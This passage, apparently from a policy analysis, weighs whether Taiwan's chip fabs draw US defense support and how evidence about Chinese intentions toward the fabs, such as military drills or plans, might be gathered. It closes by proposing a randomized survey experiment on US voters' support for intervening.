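| US need for chips brings it to Taiwan's defense | US support weakens as Arizona's output grows | A president who dislikes foreign wars |
| US fabs help resist coercion | US support holds or grows as Arizona's output grows | New military bases or weapons |

Records of what Chinese leaders say in private would be the best evidence, but they may stay secret for decades. Military preparations could provide evidence sooner. If Chinese forces practiced capturing fabs intact and China trained crews to run them, that would suggest Beijing wants the industry. Plans to strike the fabs early would suggest Beijing wants to deny them to others.

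Researchers could test US motives more directly by describing the same hypothetical Taiwan crisis to voters and former officials, mentioning the chip supply to a randomly chosen half, and comparing the share of each group that favors intervention. Repeating the experiment as Arizona's chip output grows would show whether mentioning chips has less effect on support for intervention. Researchers still could not infer what a president would do in a real crisis, when Taiwan's fabs might already have stopped production.
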